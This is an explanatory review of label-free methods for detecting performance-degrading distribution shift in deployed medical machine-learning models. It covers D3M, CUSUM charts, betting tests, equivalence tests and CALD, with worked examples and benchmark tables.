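The Detectron and the critic both require reference data whenever a new batch arrives, and privacy rules may forbid a hospital to keep old patient records on the device that runs the model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid this with Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It replaces the network's last layer with a Bayesian one, which produces a probability distribution over the logits for each patient instead of fixed values. Samples from this distribution stand in for alternative models. The method has three stages:

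- **Train.** The developer trains the network and its Bayesian last layer on labelled data. The average over the distribution supplies the model's ordinary predictions.
- **Calibrate.** The developer draws 1,000 random samples of held-out reference cases, each the size of a future batch. For every case in a sample, D3M draws logits, converts them to probabilities and draws a class at random from these. It repeats this 5,000 times and records the highest rate of disagreement with the model's ordinary predictions.
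- **Deploy.** D3M computes the same maximum for the new batch and raises an alarm if it reaches the 1 − α quantile of the 1,000 stored values, where α is the intended false-alarm rate.

D3M varies only the model's last layer, so the alternative models would nearly always agree with the original if each predicted its most probable class. D3M therefore draws each class at random from the predicted probabilities. At the standard temperature of 1, the probability that a drawn class differs from the model's prediction is one minus the model's confidence. If the model is 90% confident about each of 50 patients, a typical set of draws differs from its predictions for five of them, and the set that differs most out of 5,000 does so for about 14. D3M therefore behaves much like a monitor of average confidence, and it too can miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

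### What the guarantees cover

The proofs for D3M cover an idealised version that searches through every model with a low reference error instead of sampling models. They assume two classes, independent cases and pure covariate shift. A shift counts as deteriorating if at least one of these low-error models disagrees with f more often on new data than on reference data.

If no such model exists, the false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most an amount that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If one does, and the highest possible disagreement is also greater on the new data than on the reference data, sensitivity approaches 100% with enough data. But when f is poorly trained, the alternatives may already disagree with it just as much on the reference data, in which case sensitivity stays near the false-alarm rate however large the batch is.

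Deterioration in this sense is not the same as a loss of accuracy. Under covariate shift, a loss of accuracy implies that a disagreeing model exists, namely the true rule, provided that rule belongs to the class searched. But a disagreeing model can also exist without a loss of accuracy, since f may be right and the alternative wrong. Nguyen and colleagues state a condition under which disagreement does imply a loss of accuracy, but it would require the gap between the two disagreement rates to be at least twice the total variation distance, and the gap cannot exceed that distance. The guarantee against false alarms therefore covers only shifts under which no disagreeing model exists, which excludes many benign shifts.

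### Results and noise

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same three shifts as the Detectron. These are the mean sensitivities over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points:

| Cases in the batch | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% ± 10 | 89% ± 20 | 38% ± 19 |
| 20 | 45% ± 10 | 93% ± 5 | 25% ± 28 |
| 50 | 74% ± 12 | 99% ± 2 | 69% ± 33 |
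| 100 | 91% ± 11 | 100% ± 0 | 93% ± 10 |
| 200 | 99% ± 1 | 100% ± 0 | 99% ± 1 |

With small batches of heart patients, D3M may be a useful monitor after one training run and nearly useless after another. The paper attributes this variation to the sampling of logits and notes that D3M is sensitive to its settings.

The averages also make D3M look too good. Its intended false-alarm rate was 10%, but the paper compares it with Detectron results from tests at 5%. The team repeated the training until it had ten runs whose false-alarm rate on held-out reference data was below 10%, and excluded the other runs. A hospital could select runs this way, but the team also chose the settings for each batch size partly by how well they detected the shift being tested, which a hospital cannot do for a shift that has not happened yet.

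The paper's most informative experiment includes a benign shift. A model predicted death within 14 days from the records of over 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. Its performance hardly changed between 2018 and 2021, and D3M seldom raised an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues report on the project page that methods based on distances between distributions raised many alarms over the same period. In a second experiment, the team trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing numbers of patients over 85 to the batches D3M checked. Performance fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the strongest competing methods. This was an extreme test, because mortality was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one.

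### Data, computation and guarantees compared

| Method | Needed when a batch arrives | Work for each batch | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of two versions | A second version of the model | One extra prediction per case | Correct on average if the versions are calibrated on the new data |
| Agreement on a line | Many networks and their reference predictions | Predictions from every network | None, but a poor fit gives warning |
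| Detectron | Labelled training data | Up to five short training runs | Controls false alarms when nothing has shifted |
| Disagreement discrepancy | Reference features or logits, and the reference error | Training a linear critic, usually several times | Upper limit on error if the critic is pessimistic enough |
| D3M | Stored disagreement rates | One pass through the network and 5,000 draws | Proofs for an idealised version only |

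The Detectron can complete its 100 reference runs before deployment, and its copies need little training. In one experiment with batches of 100 photographs, ten training steps were enough to separate shifted from unshifted batches almost perfectly. D3M does nearly all of its computation before deployment. A single training and calibration run took less than five minutes for the heart data and less than an hour for Camelyon17, but finding good settings requires many such runs.

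The Detectron is most useful to a hospital that can keep its training data and has only a few dozen new patients. D3M suits devices that cannot store patient records, preferably with batches of 100 or more. It requires control over the model's last layer, so it does not yet work for language models that classify cases from a prompt. A later method, CALD, does apply disagreement to foundation models for tabular data. The critic is more useful when a hospital has a thousand or more new cases and must decide whether the model's error could have exceeded an acceptable limit.

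## How can false alarms be controlled when the test runs every day?

The false-alarm rates so far apply to a single batch, but a hospital that monitors a model tests new batches for years. If it runs one test a day at the 0.05 level and the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%. Testing several features also raises the probability of a false alarm on a single day. With 14 independent features, each tested at the 0.05 level, that probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%.

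A stricter significance level delays the first false alarm but doesn't prevent it. At 0.001, it comes after 1,000 days on average. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a fundamental trap of applying any fixed-sample test repeatedly to an endless stream. If the data shift once every two years, a daily test at the 0.05 level raises about 36 false alarms for each real shift, and staff soon learn to ignore it.

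### When the days are not independent

These calculations assume that every test uses new, independent cases and that stable batches follow the same distribution as the reference sample. In practice, both assumptions often fail.

Many monitors test a rolling window, such as the last seven days, that moves forward daily. Consecutive windows then share six days of data, so false alarms come in runs. A chance surplus of older patients on Tuesday stays in the window until the following Monday, so a second alarm on Wednesday is not independent evidence of a shift. Overlap lowers the number of separate false alarms in a month, but at least one is still almost certain over a long period. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied a rolling test at the 0.05 level to the scores that a language model gave to a fixed set of examples, repeating the test after every new score. The test raised a false alarm in 75%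 of the streams in which nothing changed.

Weekly cycles cause false alarms even without overlap. Suppose that 42% of the clinic's patients are older on Mondays and 28% on other days, for an average of 30%. If the monitor tests batches of 100 and raises an alarm at 39 or more older patients, it will do so on about three Mondays out of four. The clinic can avoid this by comparing Mondays with Mondays or by testing whole weeks. Seasons need the same treatment over a longer period, since a reference sample collected in August will differ from every January batch.

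Autocorrelation means that cases close together in time resemble each other, as when an infection spreads through a school. If the correlation between one patient's value and the next is 0.5, and halves with each further patient, the variance of a batch average is about three times what it would be if the values were independent. A test for a change in the average that assumes independence and is set to a 5% false alarm rate then raises an alarm on about 26% of stable batches.

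### Five detectors over thirty days

Singh's 30-day simulation on census records, the Adult Income data with 14 features, covered four detectors besides the domain classifier: PSI, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, MMD and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two probability densities directly. In the stable month, each daily batch was a random draw from the reference distribution. These are the average numbers of days with a false alarm, out of 30, over five repetitions:

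| Cases per batch | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | MMD | LSDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Sampling noise explains most of the PSI results. With B bins, a batch of n cases and a much larger reference sample, PSI averages about (B − 1)/n by chance alone. For Singh's ten bins, this average is 0.18 at 50 cases, just below the fixed threshold of 0.2, and 0.045 at 200 cases. At 50 cases, a single stable feature exceeds the threshold 35% of the time, so at least one of 14 independent stable features does so on more than 99% of days.

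At 100 cases, the same calculation predicts about 7 days with alarms, but Singh found 29. Rare categories are a likely reason, because the approximation assumes that every bin contains a fair number of cases, and the logarithm in PSI becomes very large when a bin is almost empty.

Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that the index's usual thresholds do not account for error rates. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) replaces them with thresholds from the chi-squared distribution that depend on the sample size and the number of categories.

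Singh's conclusions about the Bonferroni correction do not match the data. According to the abstract, the correction reduced false alarms, but the counts in the tables are identical with and without it for all three statistical tests at all ten batch sizes. The corrected significance level is given as 0.007, but it should be 0.0036 (0.05 divided by 14). MMD and LSDD test all features together, so they need no correction for the number of features.

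A test at the 0.05 level should raise a false alarm on an average of 1.5 days out of 30, and one at the 0.007 level on 0.2 days. The three tests averaged between 0.2 and 0.35 days, so both versions may have used the stricter level. If so, the table shows fewer false alarms than these tests would raise at the usual 0.05 level.

Singh also raised the ages in the census records gradually over ten days. For a total shift of 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the shifted days, with the first alarm after two days on average. PSI raised an alarm on 84% of the shifted days and LSDD on 74%. MMD detected no shift of any size. The paper's description of its preprocessing does not include rescaling, so columns with values in the hundreds of thousands may have outweighed the ages in the distances MMD measured between records.

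Random draws from one dataset have no weekdays, seasons or autocorrelation. In a hospital, all these detectors would probably raise more false alarms.

### Stricter levels and stable history

The Bonferroni correction also works across days. To keep the probability of any false alarm in 30 days at or below 5%, the clinic runs each test at a significance level of 0.05/30 = 0.0017. In batches of 100, an alarm then requires 45 older patients instead of 39, and the probability of detecting a 50/50 mix on a given day drops from 99% to 86%.

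A monitor without an end date needs daily significance levels that shrink over time, so that their sum never exceeds 0.05. For example, the level on day t can be 0.05/[t(t + 1)]. By day 100 the level is 0.000005, an alarm requires 52 older patients, and the daily probability of detection is 38%. The average delay is then more than two and a half days, and it grows the longer the monitor has been running.

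If the hospital has a long stable record, it can set the threshold from that instead. It runs the complete monitor over the old data, with the same windows and number of features, and raises the threshold until alarms are rare enough. Because the old data contain the hospital's weekly cycles and autocorrelation, the threshold allows for them. But stable records are short compared with the desired time between false alarms, so a threshold that produces one alarm in five years of history may still produce one a year in future. The hospital can create additional stable streams by drawing whole weeks at random from its records, which preserves the weekly cycle.

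*Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) sets thresholds by simulation for detectors such as MMD. The analyst chooses how long the detector should run on average before a false alarm. With a fixed threshold, the risk of a false alarm would vary from step to step, so the method varies the threshold to keep the risk constant. It also reduces the computation for each new case, which grows in proportion to the number of reference cases instead of its square.

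### Cumulative sums

A daily test uses only that day's batch, so a week of slightly high values raises no alarm if none of them is extreme. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which comes from industrial quality control, adds up such deviations. Let z_i be the monitored value on day i, such as the share of patients flagged, minus its stable mean and divided by its stable standard deviation. The chart keeps two sums, both starting at zero:

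S_high(i) = max(0, S_high(i − 1) + z_i − k)

S_low(i) = max(0, S_low(i − 1) − z_i − k)

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when either of its two sums exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k pulls the sums back towards zero while nothing has changed. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, daily values of 0.8, 1.6, 0.3, 2.1, 1.5 and 1.2 standard deviations above the mean give upper sums of 0.3, 1.4, 1.2, 2.8, 3.8 and 4.5. The alarm comes on the sixth day, although no single daily value was above 2.1.

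Two averages describe such a chart: the mean time between false alarms and the detection delay after a real change. For independent, normally distributed values and a shift of one standard deviation, they are:

| Chart | Days between false alarms | Days to detection |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 | 8.4 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 |
| Each day tested alone, alarm beyond three standard deviations | 370 | 44 |

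Raising h from 4 to 5 adds two days of delay and nearly triples the time between false alarms. The rule in the last row is the traditional control chart, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies to single images. The chart works well for large, sudden changes but is slow to detect small ones.

The best k is half the size of the shift that the hospital wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, states that this choice gives the shortest delay for any given time between false alarms. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, show how much a poor choice can cost. In a study led by the US Food and Drug Administration, they simulated a performance measure that fell from 0.86 to 0.83, a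 drop of 0.6 standard deviations:

| h | k | Days to detection | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 26.5 | 404 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37.2 | 1,251 |
| 4 | 1 | 184 | 8,197 |
| 5 | 1 | 424 | 62,519 |

With k = 1, the allowance exceeds the shift, so the sum tends to shrink by 0.4 a day even after the change. The alarm then goes off only after a chance run of high daily values.

The study also monitored a mammography model's specificity on 100 examinations a day. When the researchers applied a noise filter to the images, specificity improved from 0.837 to 0.876, and the chart correctly raised an alarm after about four days. Its settings, k = 0.5 and h = 5, gave 990 days between false alarms.

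Computing specificity requires outcomes, but the recursion works for any daily number. In the follow-up *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM Chart*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) monitored the share of examinations that the model called negative, which can be computed without outcomes. The chart detected a change of 1.5 standard deviations within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used a CUSUM chart on model outputs in the British health service and set its thresholds using 5,000 simulated stable runs.

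A CUSUM chart needs a stable initial period to estimate the mean and standard deviation. If that period lasts 60 days, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.13 standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, that error shortens the time between false alarms from 168 days to about 130. Autocorrelation shortens it further, because high values then tend to occur on consecutive days without any lasting change.

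### Betting against stability

A CUSUM chart with a fixed threshold will also raise a false alarm eventually. An anytime-valid test can keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, however often the hospital looks at the result. The usual way to construct one is to imagine a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each new case, that the data have changed. The bets must be fair, meaning that if nothing has changed, the expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it.

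In the clinic, a bettor who suspects a 50/50 mix multiplies the wealth by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for every older patient and by 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for every younger one. If 30% of patients are older, as usual, the expected factor is 0.3 × 1.67 + 0.7 × 0.71 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the mix really is 50/50, the wealth grows by about 9% per patient.

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. Fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth above 1, whatever the stopping rule. A bettor who stopped at 20 and had more than a 5% chance of reaching it would have an expected wealth above 1. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the monitor's whole lifetime, a result known as Ville's inequality.

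Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, extend the idea to whole records. They pair each reference case x_t with a deployment case y_t and update the wealth K by

K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t [g_t(x_t) − g_t(y_t)])

Here g_t is a function with values between −½ and ½ that should be high where reference cases are more common, and λ_t is the share of the wealth being bet. Both may depend only on earlier pairs. If the two distributions are the same, the term in brackets averages zero, so the bet is fair. In their main version, g_t comes from MMD, and the test needs no permutations. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) bases the bets on a model's predictions instead.

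The guarantee fails if the bets are favourable even when the data are stable, which can happen if the data have a weekly cycle or are autocorrelated. Shekhar and Ramdas also describe a version of the test for distributions that change over time. It checks whether two streams change together, so a hospital could use it to compare cases from this January with cases from last January, one pair at a time.

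### The price in delay

If the bettor guesses the new mix correctly and the change comes at the start, the clinic's monitor needs about 34 patients to reach a wealth of 20. A one-off test at the 0.05 level needs about the same number for 80% power, so the lifetime guarantee requires few or no extra patients here. But the clinic does not know in advance how the mix will change. After the university opens and the mix moves to 90/10, a bet on more older patients only loses wealth. The clinic can split its initial wealth between bets on more and on fewer older patients, which raises the number of patients needed by about eight.

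A long stable period is a bigger problem, because a bettor who keeps betting on a change loses money until it happens. After 100 stable patients, the wealth has typically fallen to 0.0003, and the monitor then needs about 129 patients after the change instead of 34. Farran's monitor divides the wealth among bettors who start at different times. The bettor who starts at case t receives a share of 1/[t(t + 1)], and the shares add up to 1. If the change comes at case 1,000, the bettor who starts there must multiply the initial stake by about 20 million to raise an alarm. If the clinic used this scheme, that would take about 193 patients after the change.

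Farran tested the method on simulated streams with 2,500 stable cases followed by 2,500 changed ones. The monitor checks calibration, so it needs outcomes, unlike the clinic's monitor. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected abrupt changes after 77 cases on average. When the change spread in stages from one region of the inputs to others, detection took 1,919 cases. The comparison included seven standard detectors with default settings, and four of them raised false alarms in more than 90% of the streams. ADWIN, which compares the older and newer parts of an adjustable window, did better than Farran's monitor, with false alarms in 0.9% of the streams and a delay of 27 cases. But its guarantee holds only for a single window, and its false-alarm rate would rise on a longer stream.

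A detector whose threshold is fixed on historical data can miss a shift entirely, as well as detect it late. In Li's experiment, an update to the language model made its scores slightly more lenient. A Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, was carefully calibrated on stable streams and stayed within its false-alarm limit, but it detected the update in only 8% of runs. A betting test detected it in all 60 runs and needed human labels only for the fixed examples.

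The 5% limit also applies to only one run of the monitor. After an alarm, the hospital usually investigates, chooses a new reference sample and resets the wealth to 1, which allows another 5% chance of a false alarm. To keep the total below 5%, it has to use a smaller level for each restart, so later changes take longer to detect.

### Comparing detectors at equal false-alarm rates

A detector can have a short delay just by raising many alarms. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, therefore adjusted the detectors, where possible, until they raised no false alarms on a set of stable streams, and then compared them. The test streams had 20,000 cases, with a change in the middle. One type had a covariate shift, and two had concept shifts, SEA (a moved threshold) and STAGGER (a new classification rule). Four of the detectors track the model's errors, and D3 is a domain classifier. WATCH, in Oda's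 own implementation, uses a betting test based on how poorly the model's predictions fit the outcomes. Oda's two-axis monitor tests separately for changes in p(x) and in p(y|x).

| Detector | Needs outcomes? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DDM, EDDM | Yes | Raised false alarms at every setting tried |
| Page–Hinkley | Yes | Missed every SEA change |
| ADWIN | Yes | Missed 60% of SEA changes |
| WATCH | Yes, except for an input-only part | Missed 3 of 5 SEA changes |
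| D3 | No | Detected the covariate shift after 1,000 cases, missed every concept shift |
| Two-axis monitor | Only for p(y\|x) | Missed nothing, with delays of 500 to 1,650 cases |

D3 and the two-axis monitor raised no false alarms even at their default settings, but their true false-alarm rates may not be zero. With no false alarms in 40 runs, the two-axis monitor's true rate could be as high as 9%. Calibration did not always carry over to new streams. WATCH raised false alarms on two of five new stable streams at every threshold tried. However, it was much faster on clear changes, detecting the STAGGER shift within 34 to 51 cases.

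Oda also built a betting version of the two-axis monitor. It raised no false alarms and took 20% longer than repeated testing to detect changes. In a separate experiment on clear-cut changes, valid monitoring took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long.

The time between false alarms depends on how the comparison is set up. For detectors that track a model's errors, it also depends on the model. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) found that DDM, one such detector, went 238,456 cases between false alarms with one simple classifier and 1,408 with another, on the same data. They count repeated alarms about the same change separately, as neither new detections nor false alarms.

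Average delay can also mislead, because it usually leaves out the changes that a detector missed. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, therefore report it with the share of changes detected and the share of alarms that were correct. They inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets and tested 14 detectors, most of which need outcome labels. One of these, GMA, detected at least 97% of the changes, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. A label-free detector, ABCD(X), almost always detected an abrupt reordering of the features, with few false alarms. It missed nearly all changes that altered class frequencies, altered labels, or removed the cases with high values of one feature.

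Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled each dataset before inserting the changes, to remove any shifts it already contained. Shuffling also removed seasonal patterns and autocorrelation, so a hospital cannot use this benchmark to estimate the average time between false alarms on its own data.

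## Can detectors tell harmful change from harmless change?

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate can still raise an alarm at every harmless change, because the 5% applies only when nothing changes. Two-sample tests detected the different sixes in MNIST and the unfamiliar sides of the COIL-100 objects, but neither change lowered accuracy. Whether a shift does harm depends on which cases become more common and how often the model is wrong about them.

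### The mistake region

Suppose first that a patient's inputs fully determine the outcome. The mistake region M is the set of inputs on which the deployed model is wrong. The model's error rate is the share of patients whose inputs lie in M, which is p(M) in the reference period and q(M) in deployment. Under covariate shift the relation of outcome to input stays fixed, so M stays fixed too, and

change in error rate = q(M) − p(M)

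Outside M, one group of patients can replace another without affecting the error rate at all.

In practice, two patients with the same record can have different outcomes. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong about a patient with inputs x. The error rate is the average of e(x) over all patients, so

change in error rate = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] e(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Nguyen and colleagues prove an equivalent formula in *When to Trust a PFN*. When the retirement home opens near the clinic, it gives (0.5 − 0.7) × 5% + (0.5 − 0.3) × 15% = 2 percentage points, which is the rise from 8% to 10%.

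Now suppose the model errs on 8% of patients in both age groups. The retirement home moves the age mix from 70/30 to 50/50 as before, and a detector that counts older patients in batches of 100 still raises an alarm 99% of the time. But the error rate changes by −0.2 × 8% + 0.2 × 8% = 0, so the alarms correctly detect a change in the age mix, but that change is harmless.

The total variation distance (TV) separates the two questions. It is the share of patients that one would have to replace to turn the old mix into the new one, which is 20% in the clinic. The formula then becomes

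change in error rate = TV × (error rate among added patients − error rate among removed patients)

This gives 0.2 × (15% − 5%) = 2 points for the retirement home, 0.2 × (5% − 15%) = −2 points for the university, and zero when both groups err equally often. A two-sample test on the inputs responds only to the first factor. The error rate can never rise by more than TV, which is 20 points in the clinic, but that limit is often far too high to be useful.

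Concept shift adds another term. If the probability of a mistake at x changes from e(x) to e′(x), then

change in error rate = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] e(x) + Σ q(x) [e′(x) − e(x)]

Under the clinic's new diagnostic criterion, the age mix stays the same, so the first sum is zero. The second sum is 0.3 × (25% − 15%) = 3 points, and the inputs contain no information about it.

### Large samples and equivalence tests

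In a batch of 10,000 patients, the original clinic's test raised an alarm although the error rate had risen by only 0.1 points. With a million patients, a rise of 0.01 points would be enough to raise an alarm.

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, consider ordinary tests unsuitable for showing that two distributions are practically the same, since small samples may hide a real difference and very large ones practically always reveal a trivial one. An equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis:

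H₀: D(p, q) ≥ θ

Here D is a distance between the distributions and θ is the equivalence margin, the smallest difference that matters. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that the two distributions are closer than θ. The significance level now limits the probability of wrongly concluding that the data are stable. Drug researchers developed the method to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one.

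The simplest version uses two one-sided tests. Suppose the clinic accepts any share of older patients between 25% and 35%, which keeps the error rate within half a point of 8%. One test must reject the hypothesis that the share is 25% or less, and the other must reject the hypothesis that it is 35% or more. If exactly 30 patients in a batch of 100 are older, neither test rejects its hypothesis. The clinic needs roughly 700 patients for an 80% chance of confirming stability when nothing has changed.

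A team that wants fewer alarms about trivial changes can keep the usual direction of the test but use the null hypothesis D(p, q) ≤ θ, an approach Liu and Gandy call robust testing. The monitor then raises an alarm only on evidence that the change exceeds the margin θ. This limits false alarms, while an equivalence test limits the risk of wrongly concluding that a change is small. With a small batch, both tests may be inconclusive.

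For whole records, Liu and Gandy use MMD as the distance. One of their tests relies on a normal approximation and extends an earlier method to samples of unequal size, which suits a monitor with a large reference sample and small batches. It has high power, but it declares equivalence too often when the margin is small. Their other test uses the triangle inequality and a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data. Roughly, if the measured distance plus the largest plausible sampling error is below θ, so is the true distance. This test controls its error rate better in small samples but has somewhat less power.

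A margin filters out small changes, but it cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones. The retirement home and the university shift the age mix by the same TV distance, so any margin on TV flags both or neither. A small MMD also doesn't guarantee that little harm has occurred. A faulty analyser that returns almost the same potassium value for one patient in twenty may hardly affect MMD, yet it could put all of those patients in the mistake region and raise the error rate by up to five percentage points. Liu and Gandy suggest choosing θ as the smallest difference that the test can handle with a given power, but that choice depends on how much data the hospital has rather than how much error it can tolerate.

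### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Suppose that 20% of the patients in a new batch have an implant that no reference patient had, and the model calls all of them healthy. If these patients are all healthy in one hospital but all have pneumonia in another, the model's error rate is 20 percentage points higher in the second. Both hospitals have the same reference sample, unlabelled batch and predictions, so any detector that uses only these data raises an alarm equally often in both. Its sensitivity to the harm therefore equals its false-alarm rate, so it does no better than an alarm that goes off at random.

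Assuming covariate shift does not rule this out, because each hospital can have its own fixed relation between inputs and outcomes that agrees with the reference data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves related results about training a model for a new population without labels from it. It considers three assumptions, which are covariate shift, similar input distributions, and the existence of a classifier in the chosen class that has a low error rate on both populations. Covariate shift and only one of the other two do not guarantee success. Similarity is not enough because it covers only the differences that the chosen class can express. A batch can match the reference sample in those respects and still contain patients whose outcomes the reference data do not determine.

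Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a standard error bound that contains the same assumptions:

deployment error ≤ reference error + λ + discrepancy

The discrepancy, which Rosenfeld and Garg's critic searches for, is the largest increase in disagreement between the model and any other classifier in the class. The hospital can estimate it without outcomes. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of error rates over the two periods that a single classifier can achieve. Estimating λ generally requires outcomes from the new period. A new diagnostic criterion can raise λ while leaving the discrepancy at zero.

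Some recent algorithms may refuse to produce a model when they cannot certify it for the new data, which amounts to raising an alarm. In the usual formulation, any model they do produce has a deployment error of at most λ plus the lowest possible reference error, plus a small tolerance. If the best classifier errs on 5% of cases in both periods, the limit is 10% + 5% = 15%, even if nothing has changed. Stavropoulos removes the second term by changing the training objective, which lowers the limit to 10%. But the definition requires acceptance of the new data only when the two input distributions are identical, so an algorithm can meet it while rejecting every benign shift.

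As Garg and colleagues proved, an accuracy estimate needs assumptions that leave only one possible p(y|x). Several sets of assumptions allow a hospital to estimate or limit the error rate:

| Assumption | What the hospital can infer | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, and every kind of new patient also occurs in the reference sample | The new error rate, from the model's known mistakes on similar patients | A new implant or a new diagnostic criterion |
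| Label shift, with an invertible confusion matrix | The new class frequencies, and from them the error rate | A new scanner |
| Calibration on the new data | The accuracy, from average confidence | An artefact that makes the model confidently wrong |
| A critic at least as pessimistic as the true rule, which has not changed | An upper limit on the error rate | A network trained to represent old and new data alike |

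An unlabelled batch can reveal that some of these assumptions are false. The implant, for instance, shows that the reference sample does not cover all the new patients. But no unlabelled batch can confirm that p(y|x) has stayed the same.

### CALD: disagreement in tabular foundation models

*When to Trust a PFN* adapts the disagreement approach of the Detectron and D3M to prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are foundation models for tables. Retraining a PFN for each hospital would be impractical, so the paper's method, Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD), changes only the decoder, the small final part that turns the network's internal representation into class probabilities.

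1. The analyst sets aside 128 labelled reference cases, called the anchor set, and records the model's predictions for a batch of 128 unlabelled cases.
2. The analyst fine-tunes the decoder for 50 steps with two equally weighted goals. It should predict the outcomes in the anchor set correctly and contradict the recorded predictions for the batch. The second goal uses the Detectron's disagreement loss.
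3. The test statistic is the log loss on the anchor set after fine-tuning.
4. Before deployment, the analyst runs the same procedure on 50 batches of reference data. The detector raises an alarm if the anchor loss for a new batch is below the 5th percentile of these 50 values.

A low anchor loss triggers the alarm, even though it means good predictions on the anchor cases, because it suggests that the network represents the new patients differently. The decoder can then unlearn its predictions for the new patients without much damage to its predictions for the anchor cases. If the new patients resemble the anchor cases, unlearning one set of predictions damages the other, and the anchor loss stays high.

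This can be written in terms of gradients. Let g_a be the gradient of the anchor loss and g_e the gradient of the disagreement loss. A step with learning rate η changes the anchor loss by approximately

−η (‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_e)

Suppose ‖g_a‖² = 1. The anchor loss falls by η in that step if the two goals do not interact (g_a · g_e = 0), but by only 0.4η if they conflict with g_a · g_e = −0.6.

Nguyen and colleagues' proof that the loss is lower on shifted data covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten datasets they checked met the theorem's condition. The mechanism was more robust, since the gradients conflicted less on shifted batches than on unshifted ones in nine of the ten datasets. A separate proof bounds the false-alarm rate at about 7% with 50 calibration runs, provided the analyst fixes all settings in advance.

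### Seven benign and seven harmful shifts

The study compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 shifts, using two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL. The table shows how often five of the detectors raised an alarm, with thresholds set to give alarms on 5% of unshifted batches. An ideal harm detector would score close to zero on the benign shifts and 100% on the harmful ones. The accuracy changes are for TabPFN, in percentage points.

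| Shift | Accuracy | MMD | Domain classifier | Maximum probability | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | | | | | | |
| Census incomes, men to women | +9.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes patients, emergency to planned admission | +2.3 | 100% | 100% | 36% | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | −1.5 | 34% | 81% | 22% | 8% | 13% |
| Credit cards, university to graduate-school customers | −2.8 | 100% | 100% | 45% | 100% | 24% |
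| Incomes, different US states | −3.1 | 100% | 90% | 47% | 2% | 58% |
| Bank customers, before and after the 2008 crash | −4.4 | 100% | 68% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Faces, reversed pairing of sex and hair colour | −4.5 | 46% | 100% | 37% | 73% | 3% |
| **Harmful** | | | | | | |
| Online comments, mention of a demographic group | −7.4 | 91% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | −8.9 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 19% | 100% |
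| Birds on unusual backgrounds | −11.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | −12.4 | 68% | 50% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Heart patients, Cleveland to Hungary | −15.6 | 100% | 100% | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| Photographs to art | −27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forests, low to high altitude | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper calls the first two detectors D-MMD and H-divergence. D-MMD is ordinary MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the median rule, not a learned ("deep") kernel as its name might suggest. H-divergence is a logistic-regression domain classifier. Like MMD, it detected most of the harmful shifts, but it was even less selective, raising alarms on 91% of benign batches on average.

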